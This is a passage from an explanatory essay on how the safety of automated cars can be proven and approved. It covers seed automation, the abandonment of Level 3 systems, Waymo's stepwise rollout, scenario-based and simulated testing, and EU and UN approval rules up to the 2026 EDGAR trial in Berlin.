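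The supervision phase begins once there is a result. Wachenfeld wants the counting to continue, because a proof applies only to the past, and traffic and human driving change. He considers it inappropriate either to ban less safe cars strictly or to give safer ones complete freedom.

### Seed automation

The usage strategy limits how far the cars drive. What Wachenfeld calls "seed automation" limits where and when they drive. The cars start in a small area, for instance between two Autobahn junctions, and perhaps only in good weather. Engineers examine the neighbouring sections while the first is in use, then open them too. Wachenfeld cites Volvo's planned trial on selected roads around Gothenburg and Google's self-driving project in California as examples.

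A manufacturer can offer limited automation on many roads or full automation in a few places. Bryant Walker Smith, an American law scholar, calls these options "something everywhere" and "everything somewhere".

Restricting a car to a small area reduces the number of situations engineers have to consider, but it does not shorten the statistical proof of safety. Even if a car has a good record on dry suburban roads, engineers need new evidence before it drives in snow or on a motorway.

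### The traffic-jam route and its customers

The first international rule for unsupervised driving followed the developers' view. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping. It initially allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added automatic lane changes.

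Such systems are Level 3 on the scale of the engineering association SAE, which means the occupant may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 2, the driver must always watch the road. At Level 4, the car needs no human fallback within its area of use.

Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in late 2021. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) that the system worked only on mapped motorways, in good weather and by day. It cost between €5,000 and €9,000 in Germany. Mercedes later raised the system's top speed there to 95 km/h, but the S-Class presented in January 2026 and the revised EQS no longer offer it.

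BMW introduced its equivalent, Personal Pilot L3, in 2024 and planned to drop it with the revised 7 Series in April 2026, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). The system cost €6,000 and worked at up to 60 km/h. Its replacement is a Level 2 assistant that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h while they watch the road. It costs €1,450 in the iX3.

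The companies gave commercial reasons. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand for Level 3 was not yet high enough to make it profitable (S&P Global, 2026). The carmaker Stellantis had shelved its programme in 2025. Mercedes was still planning a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h) when its representatives spoke to WardsAuto about the new S-Class. By November its chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, was saying that the company would skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, which he expected in series production only after 2030 (快科技).

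Wachenfeld and Winner's advice worked for approval. Authorities accepted a product that took a small first step, and a later rule allowed higher speeds. But the advice addresses only the cost of proof, and a manufacturer also has to sell each step before it can pay for the next. A system that works mainly in traffic jams gives its owner little for several thousand euros. The Level 2 assistant does more for less money because an attentive, licensed driver still handles the situations that nobody tested.

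### Everything somewhere

Since July 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 vehicles in defined operating areas. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law separately approves the area. A technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch it constantly. This closely resembles seed automation, with a public authority deciding whether an operator may expand into each additional area.

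Waymo introduced its driverless taxis in steps. Around 2013, its predecessor, Google's self-driving project, let employees try a motorway system that they had to supervise. Some stopped watching the road and one fell asleep, so Google abandoned the idea and decided to build a car that needed no driver. In October 2020 Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads are wide and the weather is mostly dry. It later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but did not carry ordinary passengers on freeways until November 2025.

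Wachenfeld and Winner were therefore wrong about one of their three dimensions, because Waymo carried passengers in cars without a driver and never sold consumers a supervised system first. But the company did increase area and speed in steps, and it tested with supervising drivers before removing them. This approach fits seed automation well and is hardly the revolutionary step the chapter considered unlikely. Wachenfeld had already classified Google's project as seed automation in 2016.

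Waymo's choice of city streets also matters for the statistical side of the chapter's dilemma, because a city service gathers evidence about injuries much faster than an Autobahn pilot. In the areas where Waymo drives, human drivers have an injury crash about every 430,000 kilometres, compared with one every 12 million kilometres on the Autobahn. The two figures count crashes differently, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion.

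A taxi company can also confine its cars to one city and still sell complete journeys. Private buyers expect to take their cars out of town, so seed automation is much harder to sell to them. Waymo's success therefore does not show that a carmaker could release an Autobahn pilot in the same way. No one set a maximum number of accidents for Waymo either, although such a limit is the central protection for society in Wachenfeld's strategy.

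### Who carries the risk of an early start

Introducing automated vehicles before they are proven safe exposes people to an unknown risk, including bystanders who have not agreed to it. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a collision, so this was the kind of accident that automation adds, and it injured someone who was not a customer. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

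But if the car is safer than human drivers, delaying its release also leads to deaths in accidents it would have prevented. Wachenfeld calls this "lost safety" and counts it as a drawback of his own strategy. In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared policies for the United States. One allowed self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early start saved more lives in nearly all scenarios, and in some the difference reached hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

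The comparison assumes that someone knows when the cars have become 10% safer. Demonstrating this would take billions of miles of driving, by Kalra's own earlier calculation with Paddock. A regulator who follows the early policy would have to act on an estimate, and if the estimate is wrong, the policy leads to more deaths. The people who die may also be different from those the cars save.

Wachenfeld's accident limit keeps the damage from a wrong estimate small, but it also limits the use of safer cars. In his simulation, the car that is 1.34 times as safe never accounts for much more than a tenth of Autobahn traffic while the limit of 39 applies. If such cars made up all Autobahn traffic, they would prevent about 96 of the 379 fatal accidents a year, but at a tenth of the traffic they would prevent about ten.

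## The other two ways out: fewer test cases and other test tools

Introducing automation in steps reduces what a manufacturer has to prove at one time, but each step still has to pass a test. Wachenfeld and Winner therefore look for ways to reduce the work of testing. Engineers can test fewer situations, or they can test with something other than a finished car on a public road.

### Choosing which situations to test

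Each factor that affects a driving situation multiplies the number of possible situations. Ten factors, such as speed, rain, light and the gap to the next car, already give almost 10 million combinations if each has five values. Without a licensed driver, engineers need a new justification for leaving out nearly all of these combinations, and Wachenfeld and Winner discuss four candidates.

One approach is to collect critical situations from real traffic. Engineers define classes of events in advance, such as hard braking or a very small gap, and record them during test drives or large field studies. They then test the automation only in these situations, assuming that a car that handles them will also handle the harmless ones. This assumption is reasonable for a human driver but may not hold for a machine, which might swerve around a car that cuts in and then brake hard for a manhole cover,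 a situation no human would have recorded as critical.

Engineers could also reduce the number of test cases by combining the influencing factors systematically, without knowing how the software works inside. A common method is pairwise testing, which tests every value of each factor with every value of every other factor at least once. For the ten factors above, a few dozen tests are enough. Engineers can still miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet road and a white lorry.

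Engineers can also have a computer search for situations in which the system fails. They define an evaluation function, for instance the smallest distance to any other vehicle during a simulated drive, and an optimisation program varies the inputs to make that distance as small as possible. This finds weaknesses quickly, but it doesn't measure how often such situations occur on the road. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that none exist. Errors in the simulation may also lead the program to report crashes that could not happen in reality.

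The last candidate is formal proof, which Wachenfeld and Winner call a theoretical approach. Instead of testing the whole driving function, engineers would prove mathematically that a simpler safety concept always works. It would play the part that the supervising human plays today. Suppose a monitor has to keep enough distance to stop behind the car ahead, even if that car brakes as hard as it can. Ignoring any acceleration before the brakes act, the necessary distance is:

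d = v·ρ + v²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead)

Here v and v_lead are the speeds of the two cars, b and b_lead their braking decelerations, and ρ the reaction time. If both cars drive at 108 km/h, the monitored car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the distance is about 34 metres. If worn tyres allowed the monitored car only 4 m/s², it would need about 71 metres. At 34 metres it would crash when the car ahead braked this hard, even though the proof would still be correct. Stefan Mitsch and colleagues, whose work on robots the chapter quotes, say their own proof that collisions never occur holds "as long as the robot system fits to the model". Sensor errors and the behaviour of other road users are especially hard to include in such a model.

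### The missing measure of risk

Selecting critical situations requires a measure of how critical a situation is. Wachenfeld and Winner admit that nobody had found a valid one.

Time to collision shows why this is difficult. It is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a gap of 20 metres that closes at 10 metres per second gives two seconds. But a car driving five metres behind a lorry at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, although it is in great danger if the lorry brakes. The measure also gives the same result for a plastic bin and a child.

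Near misses are attractive as evidence because they are far more common than accidents. But as with mild accidents, their ratio to deaths may differ between human drivers and software. A car that fails to detect an obstacle would not brake or swerve, so there might be no near miss to count before a fatal accident.

### Real, artificial and virtual tests

For test execution, Wachenfeld and Winner sort the tools into a grid of nine fields. The vehicle can be real, artificial or virtual, and so can its environment. "Artificial" means physically present but altered for the test. Two of the fields, which combine something real with something virtual, do not strictly exist, because a real radar cannot sense a simulated car and a simulated converter cannot produce real voltage. These are the main tools in the other fields:

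| Vehicle | Environment | Tool | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Driving on public roads | No simplification | Real accidents, random situations, late in development |
| Real | Artificial | Test ground | Safer, planned and repeatable situations | Set-up takes time and money, and the other "road users" know about the test |
| Artificial | Real | Car with a test driver or a more capable supervising system | Safer and easier to observe | The car differs from the product |
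| Partly artificial | Partly virtual | Vehicle-in-the-loop, for example with simulated images for the cameras | Dangerous encounters happen only in the computer | Depends on models of sensors and surroundings |
| Virtual | Virtual | Software-in-the-loop | Day and night, in parallel, early in development | Depends on models of everything |

Moving away from real driving makes tests safer and easier to repeat, but engineers then have to show that the results still hold for real traffic. Wachenfeld and Winner require a model to deviate from reality by less than the tolerance of the function under test. The cost of checking this can cancel part of what engineers save on driving.

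In 2015, Wachenfeld and Winner knew of one case in which simulation already counted as final proof for type approval. Under UN Regulation 13-H, a manufacturer could test electronic stability control physically on one vehicle and simulate the same manoeuvres for other variants of the type. Mercedes-Benz did this for its vans with Bosch and the software company IPG, checking the model against measurements from real reference vehicles. This worked for a narrow function whose physics engineers understand well, whereas an Autobahn pilot also depends on what other people do and on how a wet road at dusk appears in a camera image.

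Simulation can also reduce the number of real test drives needed without replacing them entirely. Engineers simulate each real run, measure how closely the two results agree, and then add a large number of purely simulated runs. If the correlation between real and simulated results is r, this control-variate method can reduce the statistical variance to as little as 1 − r² of its original value. With a correlation of 0.9, 19% of the real runs are enough for the same precision, whereas a correlation of 0.5 requires 75%. The method works for quantities that occur often, such as braking distances or gaps, but not directly for fatal accidents, because the paired runs will hardly ever contain one.

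### Running the automation unseen

Wachenfeld and Winner also developed their own tool, Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO). In his dissertation, Wachenfeld places it among the methods for collecting safety data. Customers drive their cars themselves while the automation runs in the background, which the industry often calls "shadow mode". The automation receives the sensor data and decides what it would do, but it cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Engineers evaluate these decisions while the car is moving or afterwards.

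Unlike ordinary test driving, VAAFO uses journeys that customers make anyway, so a million cars would reach 6.62 billion kilometres after 6,620 kilometres each. Even an immature version of the software endangers nobody, because it does not control the car. VAAFO is well suited to finding errors of perception. If the software reports an empty lane and the camera shows a stationary lorry there two seconds later, the software was wrong, regardless of what the driver did.

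It is much less suited to judging how the car would have driven, because traffic reacts only to the human driver. If the software had changed lanes in front of a faster car, the other driver might have braked to let it in. In the recorded data that driver carries on as before, so the evaluation shows a crash. The evaluation can also miss a crash, because the recording cannot show whether the car behind would have hit the car if the software had braked for no reason. After a few seconds the imagined car may be in a different lane from the real one, and the sensor data no longer match what its sensors would have recorded. Such kilometres therefore cannot be counted in the accident calculation as if the automation had driven them.

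### PEGASUS and VVM

Collecting situations became a national research programme in Germany. From 2016 to 2019, carmakers, suppliers and research institutes in the PEGASUS project worked on quality criteria, tools and scenarios for approving highly automated driving, using a system for the Autobahn as their example.

PEGASUS describes a scenario at three levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "another car cuts in". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a speed of 80 to 130 km/h and a gap of 5 to 60 metres. A concrete scenario has fixed values, such as 110 km/h and 25 metres, and engineers can run it in a simulation or on a test ground. The ranges come from recorded traffic, accident data and expert knowledge, and a common database holds the scenarios. The successor project VVM (2019 to 2023) applied scenario-based testing to city intersections and worked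 on combining the individual results into an argument that the whole vehicle is safe.

This changes the statistical task. Instead of waiting for accidents on the road, engineers can estimate the accident rate from its parts:

accidents per kilometre = Σ f_i · p_i + unknown remainder

For each scenario i, f_i is how often it occurs per kilometre and p_i is the probability that the car has an accident in it. f_i comes from traffic recordings and p_i from tests. The remainder covers everything missing from the catalogue, and it can be decisive even if the catalogue contains 99% of all situations. A forgotten situation that occurs once in a million kilometres and ends fatally once in 662 times would by itself cause as many fatal accidents per kilometre as human drivers have on the Autobahn.

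### A test with hostile traffic

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues demonstrated a faster way to estimate accident rates. They used recordings of ordinary traffic to train simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments. The training left out stretches of driving that did not matter for safety. A real automated car then drove on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by these simulated vehicles in augmented reality.

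A car that meets far more danger than usual also crashes far more often, so the results need a correction. If a certain cut-in normally happens in one of 10,000 encounters and the test produces it in one of ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. With this method, called importance sampling, the team estimated the accident rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than by testing in normal traffic.

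Such a factor would reduce the Autobahn requirement from 6.62 billion kilometres to between 66,200 and 6.62 million. Mercedes-Benz drove more than that for the E-Class. But the correction depends on knowing how often each manoeuvre happens. If the traffic model puts the dangerous cut-in at one in 10,000 and the true figure is one in 1,000, the estimated rate of these crashes is ten times too low. Simulated traffic also tests a car's decisions better than its ability to recognise real vehicles in fog. The experiment removes much of the wait for rare events but leaves the problem of validity that Wachenfeld and Winner described.

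### What European approval demands

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for approving driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in automated valet parking. A car with a driver's seat may switch between human and automated driving only at a standstill, so the regulation does not cover an Autobahn pilot in a private car that takes over at speed.

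The regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The EU has thus answered the question Wachenfeld and Winner left open, for these vehicles, by limiting the ratio of added to avoided risk to at most 1. Manufacturers must also show that they meet this limit in each safety-relevant scenario, so they cannot offset more danger in one kind of situation with less in another. This requirement is closer to the strict rule of 2011, although it compares scenarios rather than groups of people.

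The evidence has five parts:

- a set of normal, critical and failure scenarios, with more that the manufacturer derives from the vehicle's area of use;
- an assessment of the safety concept and an audit of how the company manages safety;
- physical tests that the authority conducts or witnesses;
- proof that any simulation is credible;
- reports on safety after the vehicle enters service.

Some tests have exact thresholds. When another road user cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a limit. The published values follow from this formula:

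limit = v_rel/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

v_rel is the difference in speed, β the braking deceleration (6 m/s² for vehicles with seated, belted passengers), ρ the 0.1 seconds until braking starts, and τ the 0.3 seconds until it reaches full strength. At a difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. The other road user must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. If the cut-in comes later than the limit, the regulation accepts that a crash may be unavoidable. Time to collision thus serves as a pass mark for one kind of manoeuvre, which is a much smaller task than ranking all situations by risk.

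To address the weakness of selecting only critical situations, another test requires the vehicle to drive towards a harmless object, such as a manhole cover or a small branch, without emergency braking.

For conditions that nobody tests, the manufacturer has to show "to the satisfaction of the type-approval authority" that the vehicle remains under safe control. Approval used to rely on the licensed driver to justify generalizing from a few tested situations to all others, and it now relies on this demonstration instead. Experts examine the manufacturer's argument through documents and spot checks, but they have no general measure of machine driving ability to support it.

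The European Commission's regulation permits simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to create on a track or road, but not as a substitute for the minimum physical tests. Manufacturers must compare simulated with physical results, document the data, software versions and uncertainties, and show that their staff know the limits of the tools. The regulation distinguishes closed-loop tests, in which simulated traffic reacts to the vehicle, from open-loop tests, in which the traffic is recorded and, as with VAAFO, cannot react to the automated system's decisions.

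Safety is much easier to prove in a narrow setting such as valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits valet parking systems to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid hitting anyone or anything in their path, including those that cut in late. Testers place the smallest object that the system must detect in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. Since 2022, the EU has limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year, and the European Commission describes these requirements as a condition for lifting that limit. It wants to start lifting it with valet parking because the technology is ready for large-scale production.

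### The UN rules

The United Nations has since agreed on two sets of rules for automated driving, because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of UN vehicle rule-making, the parties to the 1998 agreement established a global technical regulation on 24 June 2026. Those voting for it included China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Countries still have to write it into their own law.

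The parallel UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, belongs to the 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News had expected this to happen about a month after the June vote (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

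Under the new rules, an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and must show that their test environments are credible. After the sale, they must keep monitoring the vehicles and report on their performance. The rules centre on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

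### No required test distance

The EU regulation sets no minimum number of test kilometres. A manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criteria and has to justify them with accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests a possible target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours.

Proving this target by driving would run into the approval trap again. For 95% confidence in the accident-free test, vehicles would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death. A hundred vehicles running day and night would take 34 years. Even 1,500 vehicles, the most that a manufacturer may register of one type in a year, would take five and a half years at ten hours a day. The manufacturer may use other measures and methods instead, so the target is a goal for the safety argument, and road tests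 don't have to demonstrate it before approval.

The UN rules follow the same approach. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, notes that the draft global regulation does not set a single performance figure. A mandatory test distance would not fit that design. Regulators have thus adopted two of the chapter's proposals, selected scenarios and a mix of test tools, without first having the general measure of safety that Wachenfeld and Winner wanted. They rely on expert judgement before approval and on monitoring afterwards.

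### The EDGAR trial in Berlin

German inspectors tried out part of such an approval in June 2026 with EDGAR, a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich. EDGAR had a nationwide test permit, and the fictitious application was for approval to operate it in part of Berlin. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, wanted to find out whether the real drive that German law provides for is feasible, according to its project paper. An earlier mock procedure with the Federal Motor Transport Authority and the state of Baden-Württemberg had left out this drive because no vehicle was available.

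TÜV-Verband's *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (2026), a set of slides from April, adds that the university itself defined the conditions under which EDGAR would drive. These two documents confirm the trial's purpose but date from the planning stage and contain no results. All About Industries' *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions* (2026) reports that EDGAR drove safely from the Federal Ministry of Transport to the Radialsystem, an events venue.

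*Germany just gave self-driving cars their first real exam*, a news article by Komarov (2026), reports that EDGAR drove the route three times on 11 June and that the three teams of inspectors who assessed it reached a preliminary verdict that the method works. Three drives can show whether inspectors can apply a method and reach similar judgements, but they provide almost no evidence of how often the car would have an accident. EDGAR also lacked the technical supervision system that it would need for driverless operation. The TÜV-Verband used the occasion to demand access to software versions, updates and safety-relevant events, without which inspectors would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that the car is safe. The association has an interest in this demand because its members would carry out the inspections.
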